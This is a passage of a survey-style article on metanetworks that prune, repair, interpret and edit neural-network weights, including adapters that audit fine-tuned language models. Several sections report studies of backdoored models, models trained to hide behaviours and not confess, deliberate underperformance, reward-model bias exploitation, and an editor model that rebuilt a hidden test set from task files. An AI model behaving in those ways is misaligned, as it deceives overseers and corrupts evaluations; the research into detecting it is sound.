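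They also applied two metanetworks in a row, one for removing features and one for pruning. They trained the metanetworks separately and tried 30 combinations, which together gave better trade-offs than retraining followed by SNIP. The first edit evidently left the networks similar enough to the second metanetwork's training data for it to work. This is encouraging because MEND failed on long sequences of edits, but two edits are a much easier test than thousands.

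### Making a network easier to prune

The metanetwork from Liu and colleagues rewrites a network's weights so that pruning does less damage. A simple rule, not the metanetwork, decides what to remove. Liu and colleagues call a network easy to prune if its accuracy falls slowly as the rule removes more of it.

The main experiments remove whole channels, which makes a network faster on ordinary hardware. Removing a channel also means removing the weights in the next layer that take it as input, and sometimes matching channels elsewhere. The rule treats each set of parts that must be removed together as a group, scores it by the average of its squared weights, and removes the lowest-scoring groups.

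Each step of training the metanetwork, which they call meta-training, goes as follows:

1. The program picks a trained network and converts it into a graph.
2. The metanetwork changes the graph, and the program converts it back into a network.
3. The program runs the new network on training images and computes its ordinary classification loss.
4. It adds a sparsity loss, which is lower when more groups have small weights.
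5. It passes the error back into the metanetwork and leaves the original network unchanged.

The sparsity loss for a set of groups is

Σ γₖ · Iₖ

where Iₖ is the score of group k divided by the highest score in the set. In the default setting, γₖ rises from 1 for the strongest group to 16 for the weakest. The loss therefore bears hardest on groups that are already weak, which the pruning rule can then remove at little cost.

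A user passes a network through the metanetwork once, fine-tunes the result, prunes it and fine-tunes it again. The table shows the results for three image classifiers.

| Network and images | Computation removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 65.6% | 93.51% | 93.64% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 88.8% | 73.65% | 69.75% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 57.2% | 76.14% | 76.13% |

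The small gain on CIFAR-10 is probably noise. Six other versions of the scoring rule gave accuracies between 92.87% and 93.42% at similar or slightly heavier pruning, and the default scored highest. Tests with and without the metanetwork show its contribution more clearly. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of pruned ResNet-56 networks from 91.3% to 93.4% in one comparison and from 92.1% to 93.4% in another. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it added only 0.1 points.

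The method also works for removing individual weights. A ResNet-56 with a fifth of its weights left reached 94.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues applied the method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and report that its accuracy also fell more slowly under pruning after the metanetwork and fine-tuning had changed it.

Meta-training needs only one to eight trained networks, and Liu and colleagues say the number makes no difference. Their explanation is that the metanetwork applies the same local rule everywhere, so even one network provides a very large number of examples. Whether so few networks are enough may depend on the goal. Judging whether a channel is weak compared with its neighbours takes fairly local information, while reducing bias or choosing input features probably requires information about the whole network.

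DepGraph, a method from 2023, trains the target network to become sparse before pruning it. Meta Pruning amortises the same idea by preparing once and reusing that preparation for many networks. To make a ResNet-56 run 2.5 times as fast, DepGraph takes 84 minutes per network. Meta Pruning takes 357 minutes to prepare, then 67 minutes per network, or 43 with less fine-tuning. It therefore saves time overall from about the 21st network, or from the ninth with less fine-tuning.

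Nearly half of the preparation time goes into choosing among versions of the metanetwork. Training the metanetwork longer produces networks that can be pruned more heavily but are less accurate before pruning, so users have to find the version that suits the amount they want to remove.

### Pooling neurons into layers and blocks

Message passing takes a lot of memory for large targets because the program has to store a list of numbers for every edge in every round. In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) built a graph with 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges from a vision transformer with about 21 million weights. During training, one round of message passing on this graph nearly filled a GPU with 64 gigabytes of memory, and two rounds didn't fit.

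They solve this by doing most of the work on much smaller graphs. Pooling merges all the neurons of a layer into one node and all the weights between two layers into one edge. In a transformer, it first merges the neurons within each attention head, then merges the heads. In a ResNet, it can then merge layers into blocks. The transformer's graph shrinks to 208 nodes at the level of heads and 88 at the level of layers, so extra rounds on these graphs require almost no computation.

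The merged node gets summary statistics of its neurons, such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation. If three neurons have the values 1, 4 and 7, the mean is 4, the maximum is 7 and the standard deviation is about 2.4, regardless of the neurons' order.

A summary is enough to predict a property of the whole network, but an edit has to set individual weights. The metanetwork therefore returns to the full graph and copies each layer's summary back to all its neurons and weights. Copying alone would give the three neurons in the example identical information, so the metanetwork also keeps the numbers from before pooling and places them beside the summary. The neurons then have (1, 4, 7, 2.4), (4, 4, 7, 2.4) and (7, 4, 7, 2.4). A last round of message passing on the full graph computes the edit. The edit remains equivariant because the summary ignores order and the stored numbers stay with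 their neurons.

An attention head computes how strongly one token draws on another by multiplying two lists, the query and the key, entry by entry and adding the products. If the query is (1, 2) and the key is (3, 4), the result is 3 + 8 = 11. Swapping the entries in both lists still gives 11, but swapping them only in the query gives 6 + 4 = 10. The graph therefore puts the matching query and key weights on the same edge, so they can only move together. Whole heads can also trade places, so the graph keeps them separate until the second stage of pooling.

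The hierarchy saves memory, and in one test it also improved predictions. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues predicted the accuracy of fine-tuned vision transformers from their weights and measured how well the predictions ranked the networks, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The hierarchical version scored 0.93, compared with 0.80 for message passing on the full graph and 0.88 for simple statistics of each layer. A second hierarchical version, with no more parameters than the full-graph metanetwork, did just as well as the first.

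The hierarchical version's advantage seems to come mainly from letting information travel further. On much smaller transformers, where more rounds fit in memory, the full-graph version scored 0.916 with eight rounds, close to the hierarchical version's 0.919, but it took 8.1 hours to train instead of 3.5.

### Repairing a pruned network

The pruning test used ResNet-18 networks with about 11 million weights each. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 1,600 of them on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and other settings, and used five saved versions of each. In this test a simple rule, rather than the metanetwork, removes the smallest weights. The metanetwork adjusts the remaining ones to bring the outputs back towards those of the original network.

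The hierarchical metanetwork lost less accuracy than one that worked only on the full graph, especially at intermediate levels of pruning. The two did equally well when the rule removed very few or nearly all of the weights. Both used two rounds on the full graph and took about 60 milliseconds per edit, so the gain came from the extra layer-level processing.

The more important comparison is with fine-tuning, the usual way to repair a pruned network. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues fine-tuned 1,200 test networks for up to 1,500 steps, starting from either the pruned weights or the metanetwork's edit. Both versions had the same mask and were trained to match the original outputs. They used the learning rate that worked best from the plain pruned weights, so the setup didn't favour the metanetwork.

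| Weights kept | Fine-tuning steps needed to match one edit | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 10 | Same accuracy from either start |
| 50% | About 50 | Same accuracy from either start |
| 20% | About 200 | Half the accuracy loss when starting from the edit |

These figures suggest that the edit helps only modestly. Each step uses 128 images, so even 200 steps cover only about half of CIFAR-10's training images and probably take less than a minute on a network of this size. At mild pruning, the edit saves a few seconds and doesn't change the final result.

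At 20%, the 200-step result understates the edit's benefit, because fine-tuning from the plain pruned weights was still behind after 1,500 steps. The edited start was ahead on 93% of the networks, measured by distance from the original outputs, the same measure used in training. But both versions were still improving and the gap was narrowing, so longer fine-tuning might have closed it.

The metanetwork learned from a population of networks produced by 1,120 training runs of 50 passes through the data, or about 22 million steps in total. If each edit saves 200 steps, it would take roughly 110,000 edits to save as many steps as those runs used, before counting the training of the metanetwork itself. The calculation changes if the networks already exist, or if several metanetworks can use the same population. For example, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also used their ResNet-18 population to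 predict accuracy and to detect backdoors.

A better reason to use such an editor is that it needs no data when it makes the edit. Fine-tuning needs images from the task, which the person shrinking the network may not have. For someone who has them, the editor is mainly useful for heavy pruning.

An edit might also remain useful after fine-tuning if it is made before choosing what to remove, as in Meta Pruning. The edit then changes which channels survive, and fine-tuning can't bring back a removed channel. In the ResNet-18 test, the mask is the same with or without the edit, so the edit provides only a better starting point. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* did use masks from the metanetwork for its small networks, but it didn't compare the results with full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a network pruned with the hierarchical metanetwork's own mask would show whether the metanetwork's advantage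 also lasts at milder pruning.

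## Can a model tell from the weights what a change did?

The effect predictors described so far forecast a number chosen in advance, such as perplexity or an exam score, so they can't reveal an effect that nobody thought to measure. A more ambitious meta-model would compare a network before and after a change and describe the difference in words.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this task WeightDiffQA. The input is a language model, a fine-tuned version of it and a question about how they differ, and the output is an answer in ordinary language. A good solution would let an auditor look for hidden behaviour in the fine-tuned model without its training data, which is often secret or too large to read.

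### An adapter that makes a model describe its own change

Feeding all the weights to a language model as text is impractical. iter.ca's blog post *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* calculates that even with 4,096 weights packed into each token, Llama-3.1-8B's input could hold only 6.7% of the model's own weights.

Goel and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the changed model answer for itself. They train one LoRA adapter, A, which can be added to any fine-tuned version of M:

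1. They pick a label, such as "Harry Potter", and have a language model answer ordinary questions as a fan of that topic.
2. They fine-tune a copy of M on the answers. Repeating this with thousands of topics gives many changed models Mᵢ with known labels yᵢ.
3. They add A to each Mᵢ, ask "What topic have you been trained on?" and adjust A to make the right answer more likely. The Mᵢ stay fixed.

With q as the question, the training loss is

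L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ with A added)

All the models get the same adapter and the same question, so only the differences in their weights can lead to different answers.

In the first test, each model mentioned its hidden topic only when a message began with a trigger, which was "Your SEP code is" followed by a code starting with three particular digits. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 with new topics. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, the adapter scored 4.76. Asking the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and having another language model guess the topic from 20 ordinary conversations scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as a guessing model that was given the trigger and used it in all 20 conversations. It also scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible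 character, which was not used in training.

The second test used 8,760 training models, each fine-tuned on 100 news stories that expanded on one headline. A new adapter had to recover the headline, which never appeared in the stories as a single sentence. Both adapters worked well on their own kind of change and failed on the other:

| Adapter trained on | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
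|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

An adapter trained to name the trigger instead of the topic also failed, with no correct answers in 100 tests on each of five base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers may be harder to recover. A model can find its hidden topic by setting off something like the hidden behaviour, but to find the trigger it has to work backwards from a detector to the input that activates it. Similarly, someone reading a program's code can see what it does after the right password is entered, but can't easily recover the password if the code stores it only in scrambled form. This is a serious gap for auditors, who need the trigger to reproduce the behaviour and confirm the report.

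It is also unclear to what extent the adapter reads weights. It never receives them as input, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether it works on the weight changes or on the internal states those changes produce.

### More models and more kinds of change

Goel and colleagues blamed the poor transfer on small and uniform training data. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Introspection Adapters*, using a larger base model (Llama-3.3-70B) and up to eight kinds of planted behaviour, including backdoors, odd habits and harmful roles. They also added a second training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones.

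Their hardest test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with worrying hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. The models had been further trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model by chatting with it and using one auditing tool, then made ten guesses. When the tool was the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The lead is modest, but the adapter was trained on none of these models, so this is much broader transfer than Goel and colleagues achieved.

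Training on more kinds of planted behaviour helped less with unfamiliar behaviour than with familiar kinds. With Qwen3-14B as the base model, going from one kind to seven raised the share of correct reports on new behaviours of the same kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, where the behaviours were unfamiliar, the share rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five kinds and then levelled off.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that the adapter memorises its training models. With 520 of them, the training loss fell close to zero within 300 steps, and the AuditBench score stopped improving at about the same time. Their remedy is to create extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones:

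θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

The new model's label describes both behaviours. This raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to 20%. In the most difficult of the four settings, the gain was only 0.36 points. Averaging recombines behaviours already in the collection, so it can't add new kinds of behaviour. The adapter still works only on models fine-tuned from the same base model.

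False reports are a bigger problem in practice. Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter often attributes behaviours from its training set to models that don't have them. For example, it described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that did this, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that didn't.

### Detecting that something is wrong

Detection is a simpler form of the task, in which the meta-model only has to output yes or no. The usual question is whether a network contains a backdoor, meaning a trigger that makes it misbehave.

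*Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco et al., 2023) trained a meta-model on the weights of about 4,000 clean and backdoored image classifiers. The meta-model was more than 99% accurate at detecting backdoors when the test triggers were the same kind as in training, but had only some success with other kinds.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues ran a newer test on much larger ResNet-18 classifiers, with 200 backdoored networks for each of three attacks. BadNets stamps a small pattern on the image, Blended mixes in a faint second image, and WaNet slightly warps the image. The table shows the probability that the detector gives a backdoored network a higher score than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

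| Detector | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of each layer | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Message passing on the full graph | 0.977 | 0.454 | 0.553 |
| Hierarchical metanetwork | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| Hierarchical metanetwork with a graph transformer | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Simple statistics come close to the best graph method and clearly beat message passing on the full graph for two of the attacks. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that simple features overfit less when there are few training networks. But the scores don't show that the statistics missed 22.5% of the BadNets networks at the chosen cutoff, while the best graph method missed almost none.

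The backdoors must leave broad traces in the weights for such coarse features to work this well. Those traces may be specific to one attack or training recipe. Each of these three tests used the same attack for training and testing, so none of them shows whether the detectors would recognise a new one.

High accuracy can also mislead when backdoors are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 networks have a backdoor, and a detector is right 99% of the time on both clean and backdoored networks. It flags 99 backdoored networks and 999 clean ones, so only about 9% of the networks it flags have a backdoor.

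### Where do the labels come from?

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers planted the change, so they knew the right answer. Goel and colleagues consider this a strength. Interpreting an unknown weight change is hard, but making a change with a known description and using it to check a method is easy. Without such changes, researchers would have no reliable way to score an answer.

But people want to use these meta-models on changes that nobody planned. A post on iter.ca describes a hypothetical "weight oracle" that could answer questions about any model, and calls the lack of labelled examples the weakest part of the idea. The post suggests training models to follow known flow charts, then training the oracle to recover each chart from the weights. It also suggests using the findings of existing interpretability methods as labels. The flow charts would be planted too, though, and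 an oracle trained on another method's findings would learn that method's mistakes.

*LoRAcles* gets its labels more easily. It trains LoRA adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trains a language model to answer questions about the documents from the adapters' weights. The paper reports the best results yet on AuditBench and some success in naming triggers, the task at which Goel and colleagues' method failed completely.

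Those results depend heavily on the grading. According to its description, one version, *dynamic loracle qwen3 14b*, reaches a peak score of 48.2% on AuditBench when any right answer out of six counts as a success. The description also notes that replacing the official description of a behaviour with a loose paraphrase inflates scores by 1.3 to 2.5 times. The 48.2% can't be compared directly with the 59% for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, which came from an agent with ten guesses, or with the roughly 20% for *WaXup*, which counts single answers.

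Document labels are also incomplete, because they describe the training data but not how training changed the model's behavior. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can make a language model behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. A meta-model that only identified the training data correctly as insecure code would miss the most important consequence.

Shenoy and colleagues provide a little evidence on unplanted behaviour. They examined a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 such biases, compared with two without it. It had picked up one of the 16 by generalising, without direct training. However, it never stated the goal behind all of them, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

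Success on planted changes shows that a fine-tuned model contains usable information about what it learned. Shenoy and colleagues found that even very small adapters could bring out some of it. But this success is much weaker evidence that a meta-model will describe an accidental change correctly. Planted behaviours are usually strong and few, each with a short description, whereas ordinary fine-tuning may shift many behaviours slightly. Nobody knows the correct description of an accidental change, so a false report is also harder to spot. These descriptions are safest when used as leads to test by running the model, as the AuditBench agent could.

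### Forecasting side effects before training

If the training data is available, a predictor could look for side effects before anyone changes the model. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of why this is needed. Data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial language model, more dishonest, and its developer found out only after release.

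Researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, so Ye and colleagues built a system to find more. It searches for sets of about 150 questions and answers that seem ordinary but cause one of eight chosen behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. The system fine-tunes a small language model on each candidate set and measures the behaviour. Separate language models then judge how natural the data looks and whether they can foresee the effect. The search produced 6,575 datasets.

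On 64 datasets of varying difficulty, machine-learning researchers predicted an effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model reached 86%, so language models can already be useful for predicting effects, although larger ones weren't reliably better. Because the effects are measured, the collection could also provide training labels for meta-models that read weights. These labels are incomplete because the search looks for one behaviour at a time, and Ye and colleagues note that a dataset may cause others too.

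Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, simulate the effect of training without changing any weights. They run the original model on the training examples and average its internal states at the last token of each one. This gives a list of numbers h for every layer. They then ask the model test questions while adding h to its internal state a:

ã = a + αh

The number α sets the strength of the simulated training. The test datasets look harmless, but training on them changes a model's favourite animal, place or leader. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the relevant item.

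| Item | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two forecasts are close, one greatly underestimates the change, and one gets the direction wrong. Even these results come from a generous test, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. Someone making a real forecast wouldn't know which value to choose.

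They also forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. They correctly predicted an increase from 40.75% in all four cases, but ranked the datasets badly. The forecast was highest for a set of harmless instructions, at 52.1%, while the actual rate was highest after training on secure code, at 47.85%. The method took roughly a fifth to a quarter as long as fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, so it would be a useful filter if the forecasts were more reliable.

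*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting from the data whether fine-tuning will make a model broadly misaligned. Its results suggest that many failures are predictable, but the experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, with one split of the data into training and test sets. The paper concludes that forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies the broader question of when training on some values carries over to others. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses statistics of the data and a short trial run to predict how well fine-tuning will work, but it doesn't assess safety.

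These methods forecast the effects of training data. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) comes closer to forecasting a particular edit, although steering doesn't change a model's weights. Steering adds a vector to the model's internal state as it runs, for example to make the model more polite. The forecasting method learns from unsteered runs how an added vector changes on its way to a later layer and which directions in that layer correspond to particular behaviours. It predicts a side effect if the vector reaches that layer pointing in the direction of a behaviour other than the intended one.

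The same idea might work for some weight edits. A rank-one edit such as ROME's also adds a multiple of a fixed vector to a layer's output, but the multiple depends on the input. A forecast would therefore have to account for how strongly the edit acts on different inputs as well as what effect the added vector has.

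## Can a general-purpose language model edit weights without being trained for it?

MEND learned to edit from thousands of sample corrections, and Text-to-LoRA learned from 479 tasks. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT tried a language model with no such training. They gave it a Python session holding another network's weights and let it work out an edit by writing code, without computing gradients. They named this weight-space programming in a blog post, *Sparks of weight-space programming*.

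### Stopping a model from repeating itself

The MIT researchers' main target was Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with about 800 million weights that writes out its reasoning before answering. On maths problems, the model often repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, the editor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had practice problems and could run the target for up to 50 rounds. Astra traced the repetition to a direction that the MLP layers in blocks 15 and 19 wrote into the model's internal state. It weakened that direction by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

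| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Maths answers that hit the length limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The standard way to weaken a direction u (a list of numbers with length 1) in the output of a matrix W is

W̃ = (I − αuuᵀ)W

If the output is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 4) and α = 1 gives (0, 4). This formula normally changes nearly every entry of W, but Astra changed fewer than 2% of the entries in the two matrices it edited.

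The edit let the target finish reasoning it could already do. Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, improved at best from only 6.8% to 7.7% on MATH-500. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a critic's finding that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token from its probabilities. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia, so it makes sense to try changing those settings first when a model loops.

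### The patch against a trained adapter

Random changes to the weights might also have broken the loops. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, tested this on two spatial tasks by moving the published patch's weight changes to random positions within the same two matrices. In one task, the model is given map coordinates and an observer's heading, and must say whether a landmark is ahead of, behind, left or right of the observer. In the other, StepGame, it must work out the position of one item relative to another from a chain of clues.

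| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Landmarks | StepGame |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Patch with its changes at random positions | 0.8% and 2.3% | 19.5% and 20.0% |
| Published patch | 22.1% | 33.7% |
| Rank-1 LoRA adapter trained on worked solutions | 100% | 98.8% |

The random versions did no better than the unedited model, so the pattern of the patch matters. The patch again worked mainly by stopping loops. The unedited model ran out of tokens on nearly every landmark question, while the patched model ran out on 3 of 128. Most of the patched model's answers were still wrong, and five attempts to improve the patch without gradients failed. In one attempt, Astra designed a further edit, which scored 31 out of 128 on landmarks, compared with 34 for the patch alone.

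With a trained adapter, the model was far more accurate on these spatial tasks than with the patch, but it lost a related skill. The patched model could tell which of two points was nearer to a third 94% of the time, and 92% of the time when the question described the points as products with prices and weights. With trained adapters, accuracy on both tests fell to between 0% and 2% because the model applied the StepGame solution method to distance questions. Adding distance questions to the training data might have prevented this. The comparison is also uneven because Astra made the patch for maths problems, while the adapters were trained on worked solutions to the spatial tasks.

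### Sixteen examples and 50 runs

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) compared the editors with several fine-tuning methods more evenly, giving them all the same 16 examples of a task. The six tasks were finding antonyms, capitals, past tenses and French translations, doubling numbers, and adding 7 to numbers. The target model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has 494 million weights. It received each question as "Input:" and a word or number, followed by "Output:" on a new line. Without examples, it usually copied the input and scored between 0% and 3%.

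The editors were four commercial language models. Each could run the target model at most 50 times, on up to 64 texts at a time, and every generated token counted as a separate run. The test program rejected code that computed gradients. Gemini had 150 turns to finish, and the others had 80.

| Method | Finished runs | Accuracy, finished runs | Accuracy, all runs | Weights changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
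| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 of 18 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 8,512 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 of 18 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 4.4 million |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 16 of 18 | 93.0% | 87.6% | 374,080 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 18 | 92.6% | 92.6% | 545,664 |
| Fine-tuning, four methods | All | 86.5–88.2% | 86.5–88.2% | 4.4 to 494 million |
| 16 examples in the prompt | – | 89.3% | 89.3% | 0 |

When unfinished runs are counted, Opus scores below every fine-tuning method. Fable's average rises, because its two unfinished runs left edits in place that scored about 99%. Gemini had finished only one of six runs within 80 turns, so it needed the extra turns. No difference between an editor and a fine-tuning method remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

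The editors therefore roughly match fine-tuning on these tasks. A run with Astra cost about $1, and runs with the other editors cost $4 to $7. Fine-tuning a model this small for at most 120 steps on 16 examples is probably much cheaper.

### A neuron that recognises the prompt

Most of the edits rely on a known effect. When a prompt contains examples of a task, they shift the model's internal state at the last token in roughly the same direction for every question. Researchers call the average shift a task vector:

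v = average of (state with examples − state without examples)

Adding v to the state of a model that has no examples provides much of the benefit of having them. The editors measured v and wrote it into the weights of a few neurons.

In this target, each MLP neuron has two lists of input weights, g and u, and one list of output weights, d. For an input x, it adds

silu(g · x) · (u · x) · d

to the layer's output, where silu is a smooth version of relu. The editor finds a list k that gives k · x ≈ 1 at the end of an "Input/Output" prompt and about 0 elsewhere. It then sets

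g = u = αk and d = v / (α · silu(α))

where α is a positive number that sets how sharply the neuron switches on. When k · x = 1, the α terms cancel and the neuron adds exactly v. For smaller positive values it adds roughly (k · x)² times v, so an overlap of 0.1 adds only about 1% of v. Each neuron takes three lists of 896 numbers, and an edit of this kind typically used four neurons.

A language model classified 89 of 138 runs as mainly using a task vector, based on the editors' own accounts. No human checked these classifications, but Skianis and Likas also inspected the weights of 87 finished edits. Of these, 32 contained new neurons like the one above, 17 changed only the outputs of existing neurons, and 38 changed other parts, such as the lists of numbers that represent tokens. For 47 edits of the first two kinds, they applied only the new neurons or the changed outputs. This kept at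 least 90% of the full edit's accuracy in 37 cases.

A script can build the same neurons without a language model. The best scripted version averaged 59.2%. It did well on antonyms, capitals and past tenses but scored 37.5% on translation and close to zero on arithmetic. The best argument for using a language model here is that it can try another design when this one fails. In one past-tense run, for example, Fable found a wording that the target already answered correctly and altered the weights so that the test format had the same effect.

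### Why a new wording can switch the edit off

The neurons respond much more to the format of the prompt than to the task. In 23 successful edits that used these neurons, the strongest neuron had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and zero on ordinary text. This protects ordinary text from the edit, but a change of format can turn the edit off. If the new format lowers k · x from 1 to 0.3, the neuron adds less than a tenth of v.

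When Skianis and Likas replaced "Input" and "Output" with "Q" and "A", the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13%. Fine-tuned models scored 48% to 62% with this wording, and the unedited target with examples in its prompt scored 89%.

They then told Astra that its score would be the average over four wordings, which they showed it:

| | Told one wording | Told four wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 92.6% | 83.8% |
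| Average over the four wordings | 32.3% | 77.9% |
| Five other wordings | 5–7% (all editors) | 20.9% |
| Weights changed (median) | 545,664 | 8.7 million |
| Perplexity on ordinary text (17.3 unedited) | 17.5 | 19.9 |

Much of the original failure therefore came from the instructions, which gave the editors no reason to handle other wordings. But the broader edit was 16 times as large and hurt the model's performance on ordinary text more. It still failed on most questions in unfamiliar wordings, where fine-tuned models scored 17% to 30% and models given examples in the prompt scored 80%. Someone who can't list the likely wordings in advance would do better to keep the examples in the prompt.

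Across the study, larger edits were more likely to raise perplexity by more than 5%. None of the 44 edits that changed fewer than 100,000 weights did so, but five of the 14 that changed more than 10 million did.

### How much comes from the editor's own knowledge?

A language model that knows French can write its own translation examples to supplement the 16 it is given. Skianis and Likas searched the code from 69 runs and found that the editors had written their own examples in 34 of them, with a median of 72 examples per run. For some tasks, these examples covered up to 98% of the hidden test questions, which the editors had never seen. The editors seem to have used most of the examples to check their edits.

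To measure how much extra examples helped, the researchers repeated the experiment and allowed only the original 16 examples. Gemini then averaged 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for fine-tuning. Astra had typed in no examples in its normal runs, but on one version of the "add 7" task it had computed the answer for every number from 0 to 999. Its accuracy on that version fell from 100% to 37.5% under the new rule.

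When three of the fine-tuning methods were given the same extra examples as the editors, their averages rose to between 88.2% and 90.7%, with no clear gap between them and the editors. The editors' apparent advantage on these tasks therefore comes mostly from having more information about the task, and less from a better way of changing weights.

Such knowledge is still useful when nobody has labelled examples. Given a one-sentence description of the task and 16 inputs without answers, Gemini averaged 94% across finished runs, or 83% with unfinished runs included. Fine-tuning needs answers, but a user could have a language model write them.

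The limit of 50 runs also didn't cover all testing. Gemini wrote its own copy of the target's computation and tested edits on that copy, which didn't count towards the limit. The Python session could also access the experiment's files. An audit found that none of the four main editors had opened the test data, but a fifth, open-weight editor read the task definitions and rebuilt the test set, so the researchers excluded that run.

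The editors' clearest advantage over fine-tuning came on a larger target, Qwen2.5-7B. Six finished edits by Gemini averaged 89.7%, compared with 73.0% for LoRA and 79.0% for a rank-one weight change trained on the same examples. Most of the lead came from questions about spelling. To enable the model to count the letters in a word, Gemini calculated the length of every token in the vocabulary, wrote the lengths into the weights and used an attention head to add them up. This edit changed about seven billion weights. On a model twice the size, an unfinished edit enabled the model to name the last letter of a word 99% of the time but raised its perplexity from 4.8 to more than 10,000.

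### Search or understanding?

An editor that can run code and test its work may find a good edit by trying many, without understanding the weights. Ahmed (2026) raises this objection in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* and tests whether a language model can understand weights without running the network. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, with no tools, every weight of several small image classifiers as text, about 125,000 weights each, and asked what the classifiers had learned.

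Opus was good at local arithmetic. From the stored averages in one network, it inferred that training had stopped after about three steps. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it identified that the last layer divided the ten outputs into two groups, which were the vehicles and the animals. It also named the dataset correctly.

Ahmed then reordered the outputs. Opus found the same two groups in their new positions, but it named the classes according to CIFAR-10's usual order, and every pair it interpreted was wrong. It also guessed CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on photographs of fast food and for one whose weights he had scrambled. In a satellite-image classifier, it labelled an output "frog" although a feature that favoured that output responded most to trees.

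Ahmed concludes that Opus combined local arithmetic with guesses based on familiar datasets. He found no sign that it had traced the computation through the middle layers. Most of his tests were single runs of one model, and they don't show that edits based on measurements fail.

Goworek and colleagues got better results on networks that play simple video games. Astra and Opus 5.5 identified the right game for all 12 networks but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled, so they must have used the weights. However, the first layer of these networks shows where objects appear on the board, which a person can also see on a simple heatmap. For three newly designed games, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed the rules. It also picked out a poisoned language model in all ten attempts but never found its trigger. One of the trained adapters in the previous section also failed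 at finding a trigger.

In the word tasks, the editors usually measured how examples changed the target's internal state. In 95 of 138 runs, they mentioned task vectors or the similar idea of function vectors without being prompted. They seem to have applied methods from published research, then tested and adjusted them, rather than searching blindly.

A program could also apply known methods. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) describes one that measures a faulty network, chooses among standard repairs, such as clipping abnormally large weights or removing a harmful direction, and undoes any change that fails a check on separate data. The program's automatic choice succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a language model with 27 billion weights and the same tools. That model is probably much weaker than Astra, and the program can handle only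 the kinds of fault its designer anticipated. Such a program would be a sensible first attempt at a familiar fault.

### Writing a whole network as a program

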